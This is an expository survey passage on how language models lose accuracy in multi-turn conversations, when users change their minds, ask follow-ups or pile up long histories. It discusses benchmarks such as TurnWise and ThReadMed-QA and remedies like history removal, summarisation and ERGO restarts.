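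Rejected proposals did more damage, lowering the average by 8.1 points. In one example, a shopper buying four bags asks about buying two, then decides to stay with four. The correct total is still $300, but some models answer $150. About 60% of the new wrong answers contained the rejected value. With four rejected proposals in one conversation, four of the models lost nearly 21 points, compared with 8 for four rounds of clarification.

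Much of this harm occurs even in a single turn. When Chen and colleagues put the whole problem, the proposal and the rejection into one message, scores were still 7.5 points lower than on the plain problem. The models apparently have trouble with any text that contains both a current value and a discarded one, and conversations in which people think aloud contain many discarded values.

Changes of goal seem fairly rare in real programming sessions. Baumann and colleagues had a model classify users by their behaviour, and it labelled the user as redirecting the goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type of user keeps one goal and corrects the details, so two switches and two revisions within seven turns are more than most programmers would make. But Raghavendra and colleagues modelled their simulated user on this common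 type, and the best agents still lost half of their successes.

### Knowing the request and acting on it

A model can fail after a change of mind because it has not worked out what the user now wants, or because it has worked this out but still answers badly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that misunderstanding is the main problem. They write the probability of a reply $R$ after a conversation $C$ as

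$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I}P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

where $I$ ranges over the things the user might want. $P(I\mid C)$ describes how well the model infers the request, and $P(R\mid I)$ how well it carries out a request it has identified. The formula assumes that once the model has identified the request, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its reply. If so, telling the model exactly what the user wants should restore its single-turn score.

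Models sometimes fail to infer what the user wants, mostly after switches. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted at the end of each turn in the maths conversations, and a model judge checked its statements against the script. The statements were right 98% of the time after two reveals, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. These percentages are only a rough measure of understanding, since GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the final problems in the conversations with two switches, more than the 82% for which it stated the user's request correctly.

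To see how much a correct understanding would help, the researchers gave GPT 5.5 two kinds of reminder on the database queries. The *prompt recap* adds a sentence to each later user message telling the model to list all the applicable conditions before answering. The *oracle recap* states the conditions, so the model doesn't have to work them out for itself. In one conversation, the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The oracle recap then adds that the goal is to count the female customers in the district of Sokolov who were born before 1950 and opened accounts.

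Both reminders helped, and the oracle recap helped more. In conversations with two switches, the oracle recap raised the score from 65 to 75, recovering two-thirds of the loss from the single-turn score of 80. Even with this perfect statement of the request, the model scored below 80 for every combination of changes. The remaining gap after two switches is only five problems out of a hundred, which would be weak evidence on its own.

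Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap with Qwen3.5-122B. Its average score on 125 tasks fell from 0.778 with one message to 0.367 in conversations with a moderate number of changes. Supplying the true final request raised the score to 0.549, recovering 44% of the loss. GPT-4o also did worse in the sharded experiment with a full restatement after a failed conversation (RECAP) than with the same facts in a fresh conversation.

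These results count against the assumption in Liu and colleagues' formula. The old conversation evidently still affects the reply after the model has received the correct request, so the term for carrying out the request should be $P(R\mid I,C)$, not $P(R\mid I)$. Zhang and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. A detail the user has withdrawn may already have shaped a plan or an intermediate result, which stays in the history and looks sensible. In the restaurant example, a model might accept the move to Brooklyn and still recommend a place from its old list.

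In Liu and colleagues' remedy, a second model rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction, and the assistant answers that instruction alone. They report that this recovers much of the lost performance. But because the rewrite both clarifies the request and hides the old conversation from the assistant, the remedy cannot be used to tell the two failures apart.

Correctly restating the request is sometimes enough to recover the quality lost when a user changes their mind. Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B carry out 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shop and travel services. Changes of mind lowered its partial-credit score by about 0.10, but this loss disappeared when the user restated the complete final request near the end.

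The two failures need different remedies. A clarifying question or an up-to-date list of requirements helps a model that has misunderstood the request, but it leaves outdated plans and results in the history. Ordinary summaries may not help with either failure, since they can preserve both the old value and the new one. When Zhang and colleagues tested two systems that automatically shorten the history, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.354 and 0.392, close to its score of 0.367 without them. A program that kept a list of current requirements and removed conclusions based on withdrawn ones raised the score to 0.467, but it did not clearly beat a simpler recap that used the same amount of computing.

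More reasoning before each reply made little difference in Tack and colleagues' tests. GPT 5.1 scored 82% on the changing maths problems with reasoning and 83% without it. Training on such conversations worked better. After fewer than 50 training steps with a reward for a correct final answer, Qwen3-4B, a small model, improved from 64% to 76% on changing maths problems, and its single-turn score went from 94% to 95%.

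## Ordinary follow-up questions

Many follow-up questions make sense without the earlier conversation. Someone who has just asked a chatbot about famous game-winning plays might next ask for a made-up commentary on the last seconds of a championship. That request is complete, so the model could give the reply it would have given in a new conversation. The example comes from TurnWise, a test released in March 2026 that checks whether models do this. Most models reply almost as well as they would in a new conversation, but a few do noticeably worse.

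### The same question with and without a history

TurnWise puts each final question to a model twice, once alone and once after up to seven related turns, and a model judge picks the better reply. Another model wrote the earlier replies in advance, so every model under test reads the same history, which contains none of its own answers. The researchers based the conversations on more than 200 real ones, in which people mostly either refined one piece of work or explored a subject. GPT-4.1 flagged 64 turns as possibly faulty, and the researchers edited 22 of them and removed 39.

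TurnWise has two scores. The *reference score* compares the model's reply in the conversation with a reply from a fixed reference model, so better models score higher. The *self score* compares the model's reply in the conversation with its own reply to the question alone, so it measures only the effect of the conversation history.

Both scores are win rates. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define this measure for AlpacaEval, a single-turn test with 805 instructions whose judging prompt TurnWise reuses:

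$$W(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m,z_b,x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two replies, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. Swapping the two sides turns a win rate of $W$ into $100-W$, so a model compared with itself must score 50. The self score would also be 50 if the history made no difference, because the two replies would then be random draws from the same distribution.

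GPT-5 Chat has a self score of 40.2%, meaning it loses to its own single-turn reply about six times in ten. GPT-5.2 scores 47.6%, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scores 53.2%, doing slightly better with a history than without one. These last two scores are close enough to 50% that chance could explain them. In a test with 805 win-or-lose comparisons, sampling error alone would move a score by about 3.5 points either way, and each TurnWise figure comes from one run.

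A win rate also shows how often one reply beats another, but not by how much. A model whose replies were always slightly worse in conversation would have a self score near zero. The reference score is a better guide to the size of the loss, and for most models it was only a little lower in conversation than on the same kind of question asked alone. One version of Olmo 3 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a self score of 35.0, but its win rate against the reference model is 37.4% in conversation and 42.8% on single questions, a much smaller drop than the self score suggests.

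Length could account for some of the low self scores. Dubois and colleagues compared a GPT-4 model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote when told to be brief or detailed. The brief replies won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. After a statistical correction that estimates what the judge would prefer if both replies were equally long, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The self score has no such correction, so the judge may mark down a model that sensibly writes less because it covered the background in an earlier turn.

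The quality of the earlier replies mattered little. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, wrote them instead, the self scores of six versions of Olmo 3 changed by at most two points. But the final question in TurnWise doesn't build on those replies, so a weak list of famous plays does no harm to an invented commentary. In a maths problem, a wrong subtotal can make the total wrong.

TurnWise deliberately uses final questions that can be answered without the earlier turns, so it doesn't measure how much those turns help. Many real follow-up questions depend on them. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations, with and without the earlier turns. GPT-5.5 graded the answers from 0 to 4 on how well they met the user's request. With results weighted to match the collections the conversations came from, answers averaged 3.80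 with the full conversation and 3.31 with the last message alone. The full conversation gave the better answer in 36% of cases and the worse one in 6%, and the rest were ties.

A summary of the earlier turns, of at most 160 words, recovered nearly all of this difference, with an average of 3.78. But 31% of the answers based on a summary differed from the full-conversation answer in a way that could change what the user did next, such as a different recommendation. Some of those differences may be random, since Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition and didn't check how often two answers to the same full conversation would disagree. So in everyday chat, a history usually helps or makes no difference, and the harm that TurnWise detects in GPT-5 Chat is small by comparison.

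### Patients with more questions

Tests on real patients' questions show a much larger drop. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer questions from the public. In each of 238 threads, a model answered the patient's opening post and then each follow-up in order, with its own earlier answers in the history. GPT-4o compared every reply with the physician's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

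| Model | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fourth to sixth turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

GPT-5 lost 16 points by the third turn and Claude Haiku lost 25. Scores then levelled off, but the later scores come from far fewer threads. All 238 threads have at least three turns, but only 109 have a fourth, 61 a fifth and 40 a sixth. Munnangi and Savage also oversampled long threads for the test. In the source data, only 7.6% of the 2,437 threads in which physicians answered every question reach a fifth turn. Patients who are still asking questions by then may also have unusual problems, so the last column is weak evidence of what would happen if an ordinary consultation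 went on for longer.

TurnWise keeps the question the same and changes only the history, but here the question also changes at every turn, and later questions may be harder. To separate the effect of the history from that of question difficulty, Munnangi and Savage reran the threads with the physician's replies in place of the model's own. If the models' earlier mistakes were making their later answers worse, this should have improved those answers.

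It mostly didn't. GPT-5's third-turn score fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama each lost between four and five points. Claude Haiku gained about 3.5 points, a small part of its 25-point drop, and Gemini's three-point gain could be chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline occurs because follow-up questions are harder in themselves.

The result is good evidence that GPT-5's own mistakes are not the main cause. It is weaker evidence about the difficulty of the follow-up questions, which nobody measured directly. Measuring it would require rewriting each follow-up as a complete question and asking it in a new conversation.

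The grading may also lower later scores. The judge sees the patient's current message, the physician's answer and the model's answer, but none of the earlier turns. If a model warned about a dangerous symptom in its first reply and doesn't repeat the warning in its third, the judge may count it as missing. The judge is also instructed to expect a model to volunteer important information that the physician volunteered. In some follow-ups, the patient only thanks the physician or says that the answer makes sense, and the physician may add a warning in response. A model that politely closes the conversation then gets a low mark for a reply that most people would find normal.

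These rules might help explain why the physicians' replies made some models worse. The physicians averaged 62 words per reply and GPT-5 averaged 386. After a terse history, a model may write tersely and leave out points that the judge requires, or it may not repeat a warning that the physician has already given. This is a guess, but either behaviour would produce the same pattern even if the questions were equally hard.

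Munnangi and Savage also see a tension between doing well on the first turn and staying reliable afterwards, because the two models with the best first-turn scores declined the most. But a model that starts at 75 can drop further than one that starts at 47, and GPT-5 still had the highest score at every stage. Five models are also too few to establish such a trade-off.

Wrong answers did cluster. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time immediately after a wrong answer and only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. One error may have led to the next, or the errors may have clustered because a patient with a rare or confusing illness asks several hard questions in a row. The trial with physicians' replies favours the second explanation for GPT-5.

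In a medical experiment, conversation itself had little effect on accuracy. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested six models on 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a medical licensing exam. Each model answered the exam questions both directly and after three rounds of conversation with a simulated patient, and its two accuracies differed by no more than six percentage points. The models are old, and the patient began with a detailed account of the case, so the models did not have to piece it together as in a sharded conversation.

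Accuracy fell much further when the simulated patient favoured a wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 64.0% to 25.0%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Both kinds of consultation had three rounds, so the extra loss came from what the patient said.

### What training on conversations changes

A model that answers worse after earlier turns may have seen too few conversations in training. TurnWise tested this on Olmo 3 7B by adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to each of two training stages.

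In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example replies word by word. In *preference training*, which usually comes next, it trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes an easy way to get such pairs, in which a large model writes the better reply and a very small one writes the worse.

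The report also describes two ways to make a conversation out of a single prompt. In *self-talk*, a language model invents follow-up requests to the prompt. The other method places related questions or paraphrases before the prompt as earlier turns. In the preference data, the two versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply, so that reply must be what makes one better. Training on these pairs teaches a model to reply well to a given history, but it can't teach the model how a reply affects later turns. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations aims to teach this.

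The researchers also made a control version of the new data by cutting every added conversation down to one turn. The table gives results for both versions. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Both are single-turn.

| Training | Self score | Reference score, in conversation | Reference score, single questions | IFEval | MMLU |
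|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, original data | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 cut to one turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| + 10,000 conversations | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| Preference training, no conversations | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 cut to one turn | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 conversations | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |

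Fine-tuning on the conversations raised the self score by about 12 points. The reference score doubled in conversation and rose slightly on single questions, so the self score's gain did not come from worse single-turn replies, which can raise it.

However, the version cut to one turn still produced 10 of the 12 points gained in the self score. The extra turns did more for the reference score, where the one-turn version produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Two-turn conversations matched the full-length ones, with a self score of 43.5 and the same reference score of 20.7.

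Adding the conversations lowered single-turn scores, by 8.5 points on IFEval and 3.5 on MMLU. The shortened data lowered IFEval by almost as much and MMLU by twice as much, so a trade-off between multi-turn and single-turn quality doesn't explain the losses. They must come from something else about the added material, perhaps that it consists of general chat and displaces what the model had learned from more specialised examples.

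Preference training avoided this loss. With 10,000 conversations, the self score rose by 5.9 points and neither IFEval nor MMLU fell. With 20,000, the self score rose by 9.2 points to 44.2, and the reference score in conversation, which had hardly changed with 10,000, rose to 43.4. Preference training is therefore the more attractive stage to add conversations for a developer who wants better follow-up replies without losing single-turn quality. The released Olmo 3 Instruct models follow this approach, with 10,000 multi-turn examples among about 260,000 in preference training.

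Other experiments suggest that a large enough model can improve in conversation without losing much elsewhere. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models to wait for missing information in sharded maths problems, then answer as they would have in a single turn. Llama 3.1 8B's score on sharded problems rose from 44.7 to 71.7. Single-turn scores changed by at most 4.4 points in the four models with at least 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, lost 7.6 points when it received all the pieces in one message, possibly because it had less spare capacity for the new behaviour.

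More multi-turn data does not always help, even in conversation. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn data on Qwen3-4B, trained to send commands to other software. Multi-turn examples lowered the model's multi-turn score, while single-turn examples largely preserved it and slightly raised the single-turn score. This was a single training run, and the researchers suspect that errors had built up over the course of the multi-turn examples, which the model would then have learned.

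*CypherTurn* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only on single-turn queries made models worse at multi-turn ones. The test has 721 conversations about querying graph databases, which store information as networks of linked items. The task may explain the difference from the Qwen result, since database users often refine their previous query.

Results from newer models suggest that practice on a particular kind of work matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests of accepted and rejected proposals, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 scored at least 85% on programming tasks in every multi-turn condition, while models lost more on databases, software commands and maths. The researchers suggest that recent progress on conversational coding and coding agents may explain the programming scores. If so, the improvement has not yet fully carried over to other kinds of conversation.

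## Removing or editing the model's own earlier replies

GPT-4o scored lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, which suggests that a model's own earlier replies make its later answers worse. But GPT-5 answered patients' later questions no better when physicians' replies replaced its own. In 2026, researchers tested the effect more directly on both real chats and sharded tasks by keeping the user's messages, removing or changing the model's replies, and having the model answer again. They found that old replies cause some failures and prevent others, so removing all of them raises the average score only slightly.

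### Real chats with less history

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* covers 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, taken from WildChat and a similar collection called ShareLM. At every turn from the second onwards, four models each wrote five new replies, one for each of five versions of the history. GPT-5 compared the reply written with the full history against each of the other four, judging quality and whether the reply stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74.

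| What the model read before the new message | Matched the full history on quality | Matched it on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last user message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with no replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Matched" is a loose standard here, because a shorter history could lose by a clear margin and still count if the error ranges of the two win rates were no more than ten percentage points apart. The summaries and the last exchange still did well for their size, using only about an eighth of the text. Summaries often beat the full history and also made the new replies about 25% shorter. Tannenbaum's 160-word summaries came similarly close to the full conversation.

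Such a short history is enough partly because many messages don't need any. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of user messages after the first as complete new requests. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and 33.1% referred back without saying what to change, as in "Reflect on your response". The 36.4% is about twice the share of new requests that Jin and colleagues counted, but the two figures measure different things. A request can stand alone and still continue the previous one, as when a user asked for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an unmade Wes Anderson film.

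On these standalone requests, removing the model's earlier replies made little difference. On follow-ups, it usually made responses somewhat worse, but the version without replies still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Models can answer many follow-ups from the user's messages alone. For example, a user who asks for a program in Python instead of Java has already told the model what the program should do.

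The replies in these histories came from the original logs, so the models were mostly reading another model's replies. The researchers also tested histories containing each model's own replies. GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did at least as well when those replies were removed, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better when they were kept.

### Errors that carry over

The researchers use the term *context pollution* for errors, inventions or habits of style that carry over from earlier replies into later ones. In one example, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, which draws complicated data as a flat map with similar items clustered together. The model chose a similarity measure called Jaccard. Two turns later, the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to a similar method. With the full history, the model kept the Jaccard setting, which the researchers describe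 as incompatible with the standard t-SNE software, and the judge gave its answer 3 out of 10. Without its earlier replies, the model wrote ordinary t-SNE code, which the judge gave 8.

In a sharded maths problem, John has an 80-foot tree. He can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. He therefore gets 16 logs, 80 planks and $96. Given only the height, Qwen3-4B assumed the trunk was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated its volume. The invented width should have cancelled out later, but the model got the volume slightly wrong. Each later turn built on the previous figure, leading to a final answer of $97.80. Without its earlier replies in the context, the model answered $96.

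A long earlier reply can also distract a model even when it contains no errors. One user asked for a program that divides text into segments, and three turns later asked for a separate test function. With the full history, the model returned a variation on its first program. When a one-sentence summary replaced that program, the model wrote the requested test function. The summary recorded that the earlier task was done but contained no code to copy.

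Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, flagged context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or form of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia text or code of the same length, and the pollution disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem, not their length. But the judge was looking for errors copied from earlier replies, and the random text contained none of them. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history.

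### Replaying conversations with blank replies

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with fixed scoring rules, which gives a firmer measure. The study ran 627 sharded instructions on five models and scored only the final reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell from FULL to SHARDED by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest in FULL but did not have the smallest drop.

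They then replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" in the finished SHARDED conversations, left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model answer the final message again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 is about a seventh of the average drop from FULL to SHARDED.

The average is small because gains and losses largely cancel out. On the pass-or-fail tasks, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) into failures, a net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6 percentage points. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

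The effect also varied by task and model:

- **Actions**, where the model writes commands to other software, gained 0.223.
- **Database** gained 0.036, which could be chance.
- **Code** lost 0.133.
- **DeepSeek V3.2** lost 0.149 on average over all tasks, while the other four models gained.

A half-finished program may help the model with the next turn, whereas a command based on a guess may only mislead it. The word "Acknowledged" could itself do some harm, because a model that sees a series of one-word replies may also answer too briefly. Both explanations are guesses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reduces the risk of overly short answers by telling the model that its placeholders stand for replies it has already given.

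Blank replies also shorten the history, which might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In a sample of 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, so shortening the history doesn't explain the gain.

Like Tack and colleagues' scripted users, the replay doesn't show how a real user would have reacted to different replies. Li and colleagues accept this limit. Suppose the model asks how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, and the user answers 20. Blanking the reply removes the question but keeps the answer, so the question seems to have had no effect even if it prompted the user to give the number. In a live conversation, a user who kept receiving "Acknowledged" would probably complain or leave.

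### Editing one reply at a time

To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done well in FULL but clearly worse in SHARDED. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model regenerate all the later replies. They did this separately for each reply before the last, which produced 1,440 usable results.

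Of the conversations, 151 (63.7%) had at least one reply whose removal improved the final score, and two-thirds of those had several. Among the 157 pass-or-fail conversations, a single edit turned 48.4% from failure to success. But with each conversation given equal weight, 57.6% of edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

These figures probably make removal look better than it is. A pass-or-fail conversation that has already failed can't get worse, so every harmful edit came from the other 80 conversations, which involved captions and summaries. In those, about a third of edits lowered the score. Each conversation also went through about six edits, and each edit gave the model another chance to succeed by luck. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. For 43 of the 60 edits, all three runs had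 the same result, whether the edit helped, hurt or did nothing.

A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (−0.005). Its relative position had a correlation of −0.139, so removing earlier replies helped slightly more often or by slightly more. A rule to perfect the first reply or to watch the last few would miss most of the replies that matter.

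*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for smaller pieces of text. The researchers removed 111 passages, one at a time, from the old replies in 30 sharded conversations. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 0.02 on average, but 16 of the removals moved it up or down by at least 0.25, compared with about nine expected by chance.

For a developer with limited time or computing power, these results favour choosing which replies to check by their content. A reply that invents a fact, such as the width of John's tree, is worth checking at any turn. Li and colleagues identified the harmful replies only by rerunning conversations whose correct answers they knew, so nobody has yet shown that a program can reliably identify them in advance.

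### When the model needs its old replies

Removing every reply works only if the user's messages contain everything the next answer needs. They always do by the end of a sharded conversation, but in other settings they often don't. *Agentic Context Management* tests an agent that fixes simulated customers' phone problems by running diagnostic checks, whose results appear only on the model's side of the conversation. Three models solved 68 to 79% of cases with the full history, but 0% with their earlier messages removed, because they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

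A program could instead decide at each turn whether to keep the old replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* trained a simple classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would answer better with them. Following its predictions preserved over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the text. In a test on all four models, the classifier cut the text by 38 to 49%, and the new reply was at least as good as the full-history one in 88 to 93% of turns. The classifier scored only 0.61 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, so most of its success probably comes from the many turns where the choice hardly matters.

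A cruder compromise is to keep the beginning and end of each reply and cut the middle. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested this on spotting contradictions between a user's own requirements and found that keeping the complete replies brought no further benefit.

### Condensing the history

Another option is to condense the history. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite four turns at a time as a single exchange. This happens in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait, and the condensed version replaces the original from the sixth turn. Worked examples show the second model when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge facts and when to drop a turn. A simple rule blocks the rewriting when the user has supplied a lot of text and the replies keep returning to the same information.

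MT-OSC shortened the history by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on sharded software commands and from 74.7% to 77.3% on sharded code, but fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of recalling earlier turns. Across ten datasets, the change in performance was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit is therefore a shorter history with little or no loss of quality. Ordinary summaries did worse, often because they left out the user's instructions.

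*Agentic Context Management* compares several ways of treating the history on 107 sharded database tasks with GPT-5.4 mini:

| Treatment of the history | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.1% |
| Faithful summary after each turn | 53.3%, and 47.7% in a repeat |
| MT-OSC, rebuilt from its published description | 60.7% |
| All replies removed | 69.2% |
| Task description rebuilt from the user's messages | 75.7% |

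The rebuilt MT-OSC edited only 6 of the 107 conversations, because most ended before it could act. Its small gain was therefore almost entirely due to chance. Changing it to condense the history every two turns lowered the score to 47.7%.

The faithful summaries failed for a different reason. The model that wrote them had instructions to preserve the content and pointed out no errors in 340 summaries, so wrong answers in the earlier replies stayed in the summaries. This matters much less in everyday chat, where most earlier replies are harmless, than in a sharded task.

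### Starting again from one prompt

Some users already restart conversations. One WildChat user wanted GPT-4 to fix a program that should have kept a population of ten individuals. The model's successive fixes produced populations of two, then eight, then two again. The user gave up and asked the model for a summary, including the code, to paste into a new conversation.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart. Their program tracks how uncertain the model is as it writes. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment $v$ at position $i$, its uncertainty there is the *entropy*

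$$H_i=-\sum_v P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

Entropy is low when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The program averages entropy over the whole reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt and answers that prompt in a new conversation, without its old replies. The conversation then continues from the new answer.

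Over five sharded tasks, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with ERGO, 51.4 in ordinary SHARDED conversations, and 79.2 when it received all the pieces in one message. RECAP, in which the user restates everything at the end, reached 66.3. On average across five models, ERGO raised performance by 56.6% and cut unreliability by 35.3%.

The restarts can't explain all of GPT-4o's gain. ERGO restarted it about once every 51 user messages, and each conversation had about six messages, so at most one conversation in eight or nine included a restart. Even if every restart had turned a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, half of the reported 24. Khalid and colleagues took their SHARDED scores from Laban and colleagues instead of rerunning that condition, so other differences between the two experiments probably account for much of the gain.

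Their comparison of different triggers is more convincing, although it used only 50 questions per task. On software commands, restarting Llama 3.1 8B when its uncertainty jumped raised its score by 12.5 points. Restarting at random raised it by 4.5 points, and restarting after every five messages raised it by 8.5, even though both used more restarts. *Agentic Context Management* reports a separate test on code problems that GPT-5-mini usually failed, in which ERGO raised accuracy from 16% to 44% and removing all the model's replies raised it to 74%.

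A restart works best if the new prompt comes only from the user's messages. AC3, the method with the highest score in the database table, uses one model call to write a description of the task without access to any replies. A second call compares the old replies with this description. If this call finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the description and any earlier work it marks as correct.

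When the first call could also see the old replies, it picked up their mistakes. In a version of AC3 that adds its analysis to the conversation instead of replacing the conversation, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on code. Both were below the scores with no help, although each figure comes from one run on about 20 difficult problems. Telling the model to rely only on the user's requirements did not fix this. A user who asks a chatbot that has made mistakes to summarise the task for a new conversation may therefore carry those mistakes over, and copying one's own messages is safer.

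In the phone-repair test, rebuilding the prompt with AC3 avoided the complete collapse that came from removing every reply, but no version of AC3 beat keeping the full history. AC3's results on real chats depend on the judge. GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies to full-history replies in 84% of comparisons, but AC3 had no advantage when GPT-5 both wrote and judged the replies.

Training can make a model less dependent on its old replies without changing the history it reads. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write replies in ordinary sharded conversations. They then trained it towards the probabilities it would have given those replies if it had seen only the user's messages, at the middle turns, or the complete instruction, at the last turn. Its SHARDED accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its FULL accuracy on each task stayed within 2.3 points of the original.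 They conclude that training can remove part of the damage from a model's own replies, but the training on complete instructions may account for some of the gain.

Users could also correct the history themselves. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) built a chat program that lets users request a change throughout a conversation, such as replacing 2021 with 2022, and a model then rewrites every affected message and reply. The 17 people who tried it, mostly technology professionals, felt less need to start a new conversation than with ordinary chat. In three example conversations, editing cut the average length from eight turns to four and the amount of text by 59%. Barry and Hines did not measure whether later answers were more accurate. ChatGPT and Claude already let users edit an earlier message, which opens a new branch of the conversation. The branch leaves out the replies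 after the edited message but keeps any mistakes before it.

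## Long tasks made of many easy steps

A model that almost never makes a mistake will still probably make one in a long enough conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how soon this happens when every turn is easy. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the main test, was almost always right on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, more than half of its conversations contained an error.

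### A running total

The opening prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each user message then names one of the words. The model has to look up that word's number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

The user supplies every step and the list stays in the history, so the model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge. Any error must therefore be a mistake in carrying out the instructions. In practice an agent would write a short program for this, but the task is a useful test because every reply has one right answer.

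Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of conversations with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of replies that correctly update the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the model wrote 56 instead of 57 and the next number is 10, a reply of 66 counts as a correct turn, although the correct total is 67.

When tested separately on looking up numbers and on adding two numbers, the models were almost perfect over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and faster on the full task. The difficulty is therefore mostly in keeping track of the total while doing something else.

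### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. The chance of $n$ steps without a mistake is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives the length of task the model can complete at that rate:

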